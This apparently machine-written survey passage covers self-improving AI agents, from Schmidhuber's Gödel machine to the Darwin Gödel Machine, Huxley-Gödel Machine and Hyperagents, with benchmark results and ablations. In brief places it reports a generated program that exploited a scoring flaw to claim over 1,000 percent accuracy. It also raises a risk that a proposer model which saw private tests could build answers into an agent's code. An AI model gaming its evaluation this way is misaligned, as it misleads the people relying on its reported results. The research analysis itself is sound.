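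In 2016, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, by Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber, set proof aside and proposed systems that improve themselves from experience. Experience can supply information that the axioms in the tool example lack, such as an estimate of how many tasks involve large collections of code. But it covers only the situations a system has met so far, while a proof from true axioms would also cover new ones. The change suggests that Schmidhuber and Steunebrink, his main collaborator on the implementation, no longer considered proof the most promising route to a working system, though it does not show that a Gödel machine is impossible.

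### Can language models inherit the guarantee?

The introspection paper by Jiang Zhang's group, from July 2026, includes a theorem that seems to bring the Gödel machine's guarantee within reach of language models. It concerns programs that read their own source code, simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and produce a modified successor. Zhang and colleagues show how to turn such a program into a Gödel machine by replacing two of its parts:

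- The new evaluator accepts a change only if the record of the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose switching time has not yet passed.
- The new modifier is Schmidhuber's bias-optimal proof searcher.

The designer also adds an axiom system and a utility function. Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting program makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine, and that the Global Optimality Theorem therefore also applies to it.

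The theorem is about programs with these parts, whether or not they contain a language model. Current agents meet few of its premises.

| Premise | Position of current language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The evaluator accepts only proofs of target theorems | A designer could add a proof checker, but agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use benchmark scores |
| A proof searcher proposes the changes | A designer could add one, with the search costs described above |
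| The axiom system is consistent | Consistent axioms are easy to write, but true and useful ones about the model and its tasks are not available |
| The utility function has a formal definition | A benchmark score has one, while what users want from the agent does not |
| The program can recover its complete source code | Agents can usually read their agent code, but often not the weights of the model they call |

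Like Schmidhuber, Zhang and colleagues require only that the axioms be consistent, so a consistent but false system could still prove a disastrous rewrite useful, as in the earlier example. In their assessment, current language models show only "quasi-introspection", and the evidence does not establish that any of them has the complete access to itself that the theory requires.

The equivalence also leaves out running time, since it covers only the sequence of rewrites and the outputs between them. A simulator usually needs several real steps for each step it simulates, and the Gödel machine's utility function counts real steps. If the axioms describe the simulated hardware, the proofs concern a machine that runs faster than the real one, and a rewrite that increases utility within the simulated lifetime may come too late to do so in the real one. A designer would have to write axioms for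 the slower, real machine.

A language model could still be useful in such a system as a source of proof techniques. The evaluator would reject invalid proofs, so the model's errors would waste time but not weaken the guarantee. Good suggestions could shorten the search enough to make it practical for rewrites that the axioms cover. The axioms would not cover adding a new tool until someone could write true ones about how the model will use it.

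## The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

Language models made it practical to test self-modifications thoroughly. Schmidhuber's 1997 system made about 500,000 randomly drawn changes, so each test had to use very little computation. A language model proposes changes that usually make sense as code, so a system can try a few dozen and spend hundreds of dollars testing each one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, gives a similar reason for the recent interest in self-improving agents. Earlier systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights, and foundation models greatly reduce the number of changes worth trying.

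### Forerunners

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a function that scores it, the improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on its own text. Its score is then the average result it achieves on a set of other tasks:

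û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s)

Here, I is the improver, s is the starting solution to a task, u is the task's scoring function and L is the language model. The task was to find a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. With GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average score on new instances of this task, and one of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other tasks. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell.

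The rule for choosing among candidates is part of the improver, so the program can rewrite it. One later version kept the three best solutions instead of one and sometimes explored at random. The scoring function stays fixed, and any mistake in it can misdirect the whole process. In an early experiment, a generated program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000 percent.

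*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can rewrite all of its own code, including the code that does the rewriting. The agent reads its functions from the computer's memory and replaces them while the program runs. It can also test its current problem-solving method. The language model receives the score and chooses what to do next, but no fixed rule makes it keep a good change or undo a bad one. With GPT-3.5, the agent solved 64.2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.4 percent for the best agent from a system in which the part that designs agents was fixed. On three other tests, its lead was 1.5 points or less.

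*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, describes a software-writing agent that edits its own codebase to improve its benchmark performance, speed and cost. According to Jenny Zhang and colleagues, whose Darwin Gödel Machine appeared at about the same time, each new version of this agent starts from the best one so far.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

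Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune released the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in May 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and to Darwinian evolution, in which variants appear without being checked first, and selection acts on them afterwards.

The DGM starts with one simple coding agent. It has a foundation model, a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. From then on, the DGM keeps an archive, the stored collection of agents from which it chooses the next one to modify. Each iteration has five steps:

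1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Give the parent's code and its record on a failed task to another language model, which proposes one improvement.
3. Let the parent make this change to a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. Test the child on a benchmark.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

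The choice of a parent is random but weighted. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its benchmark tasks and has n working children, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50 percent. The second factor halves the weight of an agent with one working child and cuts it to a tenth for an agent with nine. An agent with a perfect score is not eligible because its benchmark score cannot improve.

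An invented archive of three agents shows the effect:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 29% |
| B | 40% | 3 | 0.067 | 41% |
| C | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 30% |

Agent C has the best score, but it has already had nine working children, so agent A is almost as likely to be the next parent. Every eligible agent always has a nonzero chance of being chosen.

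Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own test logs and proposing the next change. In their experiments, however, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this because they found that it reasoned better than the alternatives. They gave o1 the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted solution and the benchmark's private tests with their results. They asked it for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written like a GitHub issue, which programmers use to report problems and request features. The parent then treated the issue as an ordinary programming task.

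Because o1's input included the private tests, its output could have contained answers that the agent then built into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified agents by hand and found no sign of this.

Testing uses the most resources, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts another 50. It attempts a further 140 if it solves more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive.

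The larger test matters because scores on small ones are noisy. If an agent solves 40 percent of such tasks in the long run, then about two times out of three it will score between 34 and 46 percent on a 60-task test. With 200 tasks, that range narrows to about 36.5 to 43.5 percent.

The parent agent edits a copy of itself, so a bad edit cannot damage the parent. If an edit broke the copy's file editor, the copy would fail the first tests, and the search would continue from the intact parent. A Gödel machine has no earlier version to return to unless its new software keeps one.

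### A child does not have to be better than its parent

The DGM adds a child to its archive if the child can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A child that solves 10 percent of the tasks is kept even if its parent solved 40 percent. Summaries often give the impression that the DGM keeps a change only if the benchmark score goes up, and Zhang and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that the system "empirically validates each change using coding benchmarks". They also write that evolution-inspired methods keep a new solution if it is "interestingly new", but the DGM doesn't test whether a child meets that description.

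The acceptance rule is therefore very weak. The benchmark score later determines how likely an agent is to become a parent and, at the end of the run, which agent counts as the result. The DGM removes nothing from the archive, so the best recorded score can never fall, whether or not any particular change was an improvement.

The name also suggests that the machine can rewrite all of itself. The agents can change their prompts, tools and workflow, but several parts of the system stay fixed:

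- **The foundation model.** An agent can change how it calls the model but not the model itself. Ren and colleagues distinguish improving the model from improving the scaffold around it, their term for agent code, and describe changes to the scaffold as usually faster and easier to reverse. Zhang and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to agents that rewrite the program that trains their model, but left this for later because training is expensive.
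- **The selection procedure.** The agents cannot change how the DGM chooses parents or what enters the archive. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the search loop has its own file, separate from the coding agent.
- **The benchmark.** The same tasks define success from the first iteration to the last.

The DGM consists of a population of agents that can rewrite themselves and a search procedure that none of them can change. In this respect, it is closer to Schmidhuber's 1994 learner than to a Gödel machine, which can replace even its acceptance rule. Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed to save computation. Testing whether a new way of choosing parents is better would require running a whole search with it, and they expected that improving the search procedure too could take exponentially more computation.

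### The experiments of 2025

SWE-bench consists of problem reports from real Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and one report and has to fix the problem. Private tests then check the fix. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people removed unsolvable tasks, although it still has flaws that a later section covers. They also used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most Polyglot tasks require writing a solution in a single file.

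Each run produced one new agent per iteration for 80 iterations. In both experiments, the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. They also used it for the SWE-bench tests, but used the cheaper o3-mini for the Polyglot tests.

On 200 tasks selected from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0 percent for the starting agent to 50.0 percent for the best one. The selection is narrow, with 153 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and the other 47 from two more projects.

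OpenHands, a human-designed coding agent, scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 tasks with the same foundation model. In April 2025 it was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Because Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a simple agent, the run mainly matched what people had already achieved, though nobody designed the individual changes.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was more than two thirds of the gain on the sample. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, but the best agent did about 7 points worse on the full one. Such a drop is expected when the highest scorer is picked from many agents, because some of its advantage on the sample was luck or a good fit to those tasks.

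### What the archive and self-modification each contribute

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with one component removed or changed at a time. Such comparisons are known as ablations.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
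| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the system, the starting agent makes all the changes. There is still an archive, but the agents in it no longer modify themselves. This version achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 points on Polyglot. A fixed agent that followed o1's suggestions could therefore produce more than half of the improvement without self-modification.

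Progress almost stopped without an archive. The version without an archive always continues from the newest agent that can edit code, however badly it scores, so it cannot go back to an earlier agent after a harmful change. The changed agent has to repair the damage itself. The success-story algorithm dealt with the same problem by undoing changes.

Always choosing the best agent as the parent, as Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison did, avoids that problem but abandons every other line of development. This greedy choice reached about the same scores as the version without self-modification, which suggests that some weaker agents in the full run had descendants that it would have missed.

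Three repeated runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 38.0 percent was not a lucky result. Zhang and colleagues report no such repeats for SWE-bench or for the changed versions, which limits these comparisons. Unequal budgets limit them too. All versions had the same number of iterations, but the full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed modifier and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000.

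The full run cost more partly because more of its agents succeeded, and an agent that fails the first 10 tasks needs no further testing. In the full run, 51.3 percent of the new agents, or about 41 of 80, could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent, or 26, in each of the two cheaper versions. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing 41 costs over $14,000 before the best ones attempt another 140 tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra cost is worthwhile because the cheaper versions stop improving. The version with a fixed modifier did level off early, but they did not test what it would have achieved with another $12,000.

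### Other models and other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the DGM's changes were useful elsewhere or only exploited quirks of one model or benchmark. They took the best agent from each run and changed either its foundation model or the benchmark.

| Run that produced the agent | What changed | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
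| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred well. On Polyglot, which played no part in its development, it came within 2 points of the agent that the DGM had developed on that benchmark. It gained over 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting agent scored 1 point lower with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly because an agent that has to rewrite whole files cannot make much use of a better model.

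The agent from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. With either Claude model, its changes added just over 1 point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but that claim is too strong for this agent. Replacing the model, which the agents could not do, helped more on Polyglot than all the changes to the agent code together. The simple starting agent scored 32.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the best agent scored with o3-mini after the run.

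Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent developed on all the languages.

### A line of descent with two dips

Six changes separate the starting agent from the best agent of the SWE-bench run. They appear here in the order in which the agents made them:

1. The agent checks whether its solution is empty or changes only test files. If so, it tries again, for up to three attempts in all.
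2. It can view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. It can replace one piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the file.
4. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
5. It produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and has a model choose the best.
6. It sees its earlier solutions and their test results before each new attempt, and asks the model to choose only if the best test scores are tied.

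The new editing command in the third change shows how much an agent's score can depend on design details. Agent 24 in the archive, which introduced the command, scored 40.5 percent, and many later agents descend from it. Agent 6's modification had the same aim but kept the old command and added several options to it. That agent scored only 23.3 percent. Both designs seem reasonable before testing, and the tests show which scored better but not why.

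Along this line, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues report that in both cases the same path later led to an agent that outperformed all of its predecessors.

If the DGM had kept a child only when it scored higher than its parent, it would have discarded an ancestor of the best agent at iteration 4. None of that ancestor's descendants, including the best agent, would have existed. The search might still have found the same six features, but it would have had to start again from the ancestor's parent.

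A lower score can precede a higher one because some changes are useful only in combination. In a hypothetical example, an agent that solves 30 percent of its tasks starts to produce three solutions to each task but picks one at random. The extra work sometimes makes it run out of time, so its score drops to 27 percent. Its child still produces three solutions but tests them to choose one, and solves 42 percent. A search that keeps only changes that raise the score would reject the first change and so never reach the second.

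The dips may also be partly due to noise. On 60 tasks, an agent that is slightly better than its parent will often score lower by chance. A strict rule would reject it, and would sometimes accept a slightly worse agent that scored higher by chance. Repeating the tests would reduce these errors, but the rule would still reject changes that really do lower the score at first.

In principle, a Gödel machine could accept a change of this kind if it proved that later rewrites would make up for the temporary loss. The DGM does not estimate how useful an agent will turn out to be. It keeps every agent that works, so it uses some of its iterations on agents that lead to no improvement.

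### The assumption behind the benchmark score

The DGM uses an agent's benchmark score to measure how well the agent programs and to indicate how well it will modify itself. Zhang and colleagues call the connection between the two abilities a key assumption. Modifying an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at modifying itself. If this holds, selecting for high scores also selects for good modifiers, and improvements can build on each other.

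They consider this an advantage over the Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent, whose tasks do not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. An agent that gets better at school mathematics does not necessarily get better at rewriting code. Zelikman and colleagues had noted this problem in the Self-Taught Optimizer, where an improver that does better on other tasks may not be better at improving itself.

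*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, presents the connection as shown by the results. The experiments give it some support. When agents modified themselves, about 41 of 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 when the starting agent made all the changes. The best score was also higher. Some of the individual changes also make the connection plausible. For example, an agent with a precise editing command can use it on its own code as well as on Django's.

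In the DGM, the assumption is more plausible for implementing a change than for choosing one. The parent receives a written request and carries it out in a Python codebase, which closely resembles a SWE-bench task. But o1 chooses what to request, and the quality of the child also depends on that choice. A parent's score is therefore weak evidence of whether the next proposed change will be worth making.

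The Polyglot results give a more specific reason for doubt. In that experiment, the agents took the tests with o3-mini but modified themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agent's changes raised its score by 16.5 points with o3-mini but by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By Polyglot's measure, then, the agent had hardly improved at programming when it used the model that did the modifying. Yet the full system scored 10 points higher on the sample than the version with a fixed modifier. Either the changes helped the agents edit their own code in ways that Polyglot does not measure, or much of the gap has another cause, such as chance.

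Some changes could also affect one ability and not the other. If an agent added advice about Django's conventions to its prompts, its SWE-bench score would probably rise, because three quarters of the tasks concern Django, but it would be no better at modifying itself. If an agent instead reorganised its own code to make later changes easier, its descendants might benefit for the rest of the run, but its score would stay the same, so the DGM would be no more likely to choose it as a parent. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing agents' scores with those of their descendants. The next section covers evidence that an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how well its descendants will do.

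## Judging a change by the agents that descend from it

A change to an agent affects both the tasks it can solve now and the further improvements its descendants can make. The Gödel machine's target theorem covers both effects, because Schmidhuber defined utility over the rest of the machine's life. A benchmark score measures only the first, so it would be the same even if every later change to the agent were bound to fail.

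The difference matters most early in a search. Suppose agent P solves 50 percent of its tasks, but all its descendants do worse. Agent Q solves 40 percent, and each generation of its descendants solves 5 percentage points more than the last. With one modification left, P is the better choice, because Q's descendants can only reach 45 percent. With four left, Q's descendants can reach 60 percent, which testing P and Q alone would not reveal.

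Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark score as a measure of both abilities in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works. Their group, which includes Schmidhuber, released the paper in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026.

### How well a score predicts the success of descendants

Wang and colleagues let three self-improving systems finish their runs and then examined the agents' family trees. For each agent, they took the highest score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and calculated how closely each system's own ratings correlated with these scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. The main correlations give more weight to ratings based on more tests, and those in brackets weight all agents equally.

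| System | How it rates an agent | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Own score | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.274 (0.274) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.383 (0.357) |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scores of its clade | 0.778 (0.512) | 0.626 (0.873) |

An agent's own score is therefore a weak guide. Squaring the correlations shows that it accounts for only 8 to 20 percent of the variation in how well its best descendant does. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, using "metaproductivity" for an agent's capacity to lead to better agents.

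Part of the mismatch is probably noise. Scores from 60 tasks or fewer vary by chance, so they would not correlate perfectly even if programming and self-modification were the same skill. The highest score among an agent's descendants also tends to rise with the number of descendants, and the search gives some agents many more than others.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's higher correlations depend on the test results of an agent's descendants, which do not exist when the agent is new. To avoid predicting a result from itself, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The correlations show that the results of an agent's other descendants predict its best descendant's result fairly well, but not that anyone can recognise a promising agent before it has descendants.

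### Clade metaproductivity

A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley used the term in the 1950s, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine is named after him. Here, a clade is an agent together with all the agents descended from it by self-modification. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as

CMP(a) = E[ U(the agent selected from a's clade when the search ends) ]

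U is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and E is the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go. If the final selection always picks the best agent, CMP is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will ever contain. CMP depends on the remaining budget and on how the search chooses parents. In the earlier example, if the search uses all its remaining modifications on Q's line, Q's CMP is 45 percent with one modification left and 60 percent with four.

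They also define a global version as the expected score of the final agent from the whole tree after the search expands a given agent. A search should ideally maximise this score, but they considered it too broad to estimate.

CMP concerns the future, so a search has to estimate it from the past. The estimate is the success rate of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by all agents in a's clade / tests taken by all agents in a's clade

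The following invented tree has a starting agent S with two children, A and B, which have two children each. Every agent has taken 60 tests.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Own score | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | none | 18 | 30.0% | 167/420 = 39.8% |
| A | S | 30 | 50.0% | 69/180 = 38.3% |
| A1 | A | 18 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| A2 | A | 21 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| B | S | 24 | 40.0% | 80/180 = 44.4% |
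| B1 | B | 27 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| B2 | B | 29 | 48.3% | 48.3% |

Agent A has the best score in the tree, but both its children score much lower. Agent B scores 10 points lower than A, but both its children score higher than B. A search that always modifies the best scorer would choose A again. A ranks only fifth of seven by estimated CMP, while B and its children take the top three places.

The success-story algorithm also credited a change for what later changes achieved, but it followed a single sequence of changes. A search over a tree can compare two alternatives that started from the same agent.

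### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it exists. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates the two operations. At each step, it either creates one new agent or gives one existing agent a single task:

1. Let N be the number of tests so far. If N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, create a new agent. Otherwise, run a test.
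2. To create an agent, draw a random number for every agent in the tree from a distribution centred near its estimated CMP. The agent with the highest number modifies itself, and the result joins the tree as its child.
3. To run a test, draw the random numbers from distributions based on each agent's own results, and give a task to the agent with the highest number.
4. When the budget runs out, return the agent whose own test results give the most confidence in a high score.

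Under the rule in step 1, 800 tests allow for about 55 agents, compared with only 13 if each agent took 60 tests. An agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops receiving more.

Drawing at random in this way is a standard method called Thompson sampling. The distribution is wider for a clade with fewer tests, so the search sometimes tries an agent whose value is still uncertain. The search also narrows all the distributions as the budget runs down. If A and B were the only candidates in the invented tree, it would choose B about 88 percent of the time at the start and 95 percent with half the budget left. With all seven agents available, it would choose A or one of A's children only a few percent of the time, compared with about a third for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

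### What knowing the true value would allow

Wang and colleagues proved that a machine with access to every agent's true CMP could imitate a Gödel machine. In their setting, the machine holds a parent and a child. It discards one, and the other produces the next child. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the two agents it holds.

The proof follows from the definition. Since the machine discards everything outside the chosen agent's clade, that clade must contain the final agent. Each candidate's CMP is therefore the expected utility of choosing it. A Gödel machine would prove which choice has the higher expected utility, but a machine that has both values can compare them instead. In a tie, it keeps the parent.

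The theorem relies on the following assumptions:

- **Only the final agent counts.** The machine earns no reward during the search, whereas Schmidhuber's machine earns reward throughout its life.
- **Trials are repeatable.** An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or on what happened before. Schmidhuber's machine has one life and cannot reset its environment.
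- **The axiom system is complete and describes the utility function fully.** The machine can then settle every comparison without running tests.
- **The budget is finite and known.**
- **Proofs use none of the budget.**
- **Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.**

The assumptions about axioms and proofs that use no resources remove the main obstacles to building a Gödel machine. The remaining claim is close to a tautology, because a machine that knows the expected outcome of every choice can always choose the best one. The theorem is still useful because it states what a search should try to estimate, but it does not show that anyone can estimate it well.

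### What an estimate loses

Every choice would be optimal under the theorem's assumptions if the search used the true CMP. Because it uses an estimate, it can choose the wrong parent, and Wang and colleagues give no limit on how often this happens or how much worse it can make the result.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's formula for estimating CMP also averages over a clade, although CMP depends on the clade's best member. Suppose one agent's children solve 70 and 10 percent of their tasks, while both children of another solve 45 percent. With equal numbers of tests, the averages are 40 and 45 percent, so the clade with the best agent looks worse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this error by giving more tests to agents that do well. If the 70 percent agent has taken 50 tests and its sibling 10, their average rises to 60 percent.

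Another difference is that the formula ignores the remaining budget. Two clades with the same record get the same estimate whether the search can make one more modification or a hundred. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score, which the mismatch gives us reason to doubt. Early scores can also be too high, because easy tasks finish first when many tests run at once. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their scores fell quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

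The archive is another way the search differs from the theorem's setting. In the invented tree, A's true CMP is at least 50 percent if the final selection is reliable, because A itself could be the final agent. In the theorem's setting, the machine has to choose A to keep it as a possible final agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps every agent in its archive, so modifying A again is worthwhile only for what its new descendants might add. Even the true CMP would therefore not always identify the best agent to modify.

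### Results with the same models and tasks

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini took the tests. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder modified the agents and a small version took the tests.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
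|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified by two tasks out of 60. The paper reports one result per system with no margin of error, so chance could explain the difference. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also took much less time, partly because it chose better parents and partly because it ran many modifications and tests in parallel, which the other systems did not do in the same way.

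A longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, leaving out the 93 tasks the two benchmarks share. It solved 40.1 percent of the remaining tasks, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, all with the same model. The resulting agent solved only one more of the 207 tasks than SWE-agent, which supports the claim that the search reached the level of human designers but not that it surpassed them.

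### Hyperagents: an editable procedure for making changes

Choosing a better parent does not improve how the parent decides what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written for coding agents turned failed tasks into requests for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agents edit. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune had also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and several of the other *Hyperagents* researchers were at Meta.

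A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent solves tasks. The meta agent receives the location of the program's code, the results of earlier tests and the number of iterations left, and may change any of the code, including its own. Both parts start out very simple. The initial task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer.

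The main experiments keep the language model, tasks, tests and method for choosing parents fixed. Since the search chooses parents as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, it never measures the quality of a meta agent directly. A better meta agent spreads only if its descendants do better at the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system five times and reported medians. On Polyglot, hyperagents used the same model and number of iterations as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score on the 50-task sample rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38.0 percent. On the full benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The editable procedure did about as well at coding as the hand-written one, but no better.

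The other tasks test whether the method works where solving a task and editing code require different skills. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robot control, it writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. The agents practised on walking forward, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. Both scores have a minimum of 0, and higher is better.

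| Version | Paper review | Robot control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the progress in paper review. Random guessing would get some of the yes-or-no questions right, but the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. During one run, an agent that accepted 94 percent of the papers was right 52 percent of the time. Measured from that baseline, the gain in judgement is closer to 20 points than to 70.

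Hyperagents also scored higher than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their main advantage is that nobody had to rewrite the improvement procedure for each new task.

### Does a better improvement procedure work elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They chose which agents to move by how much each agent's descendants had improved on that agent, giving less credit for improvements many generations later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly selects agents by their descendants, although the runs that produced these hyperagents had not.

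A frozen meta agent produced new task agents for 50 iterations. The metric imp@50 measures the gain in test score from the initial task agent to the best new one. Moving the hyperagent's meta agent and task agent separately shows which of them matters.

| What they moved to the new task | imp@50 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
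| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can separately improve its ability to improve. Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 in the same kind of test.

The evolved meta agents had acquired tools useful for any task. One tool recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes on what had worked. According to one note, the agent from generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, the agent from generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

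As in paper review, however, the starting score of 0.0 was due to a formatting failure, so some of the 0.630 gain came from giving readable answers. The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could continue to change, the moved hyperagents scored 0.640 after 200 iterations, compared with 0.610 for new ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. A good improvement procedure saved time, but the experiment does not show that it led to better agents in the end. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

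In early experiments, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the rules they wrote beat random selection but not the carefully designed rule. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) instead gave hyperagents the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, and used the combination as the baseline for their work on changing the evaluator.

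### More evidence for each change

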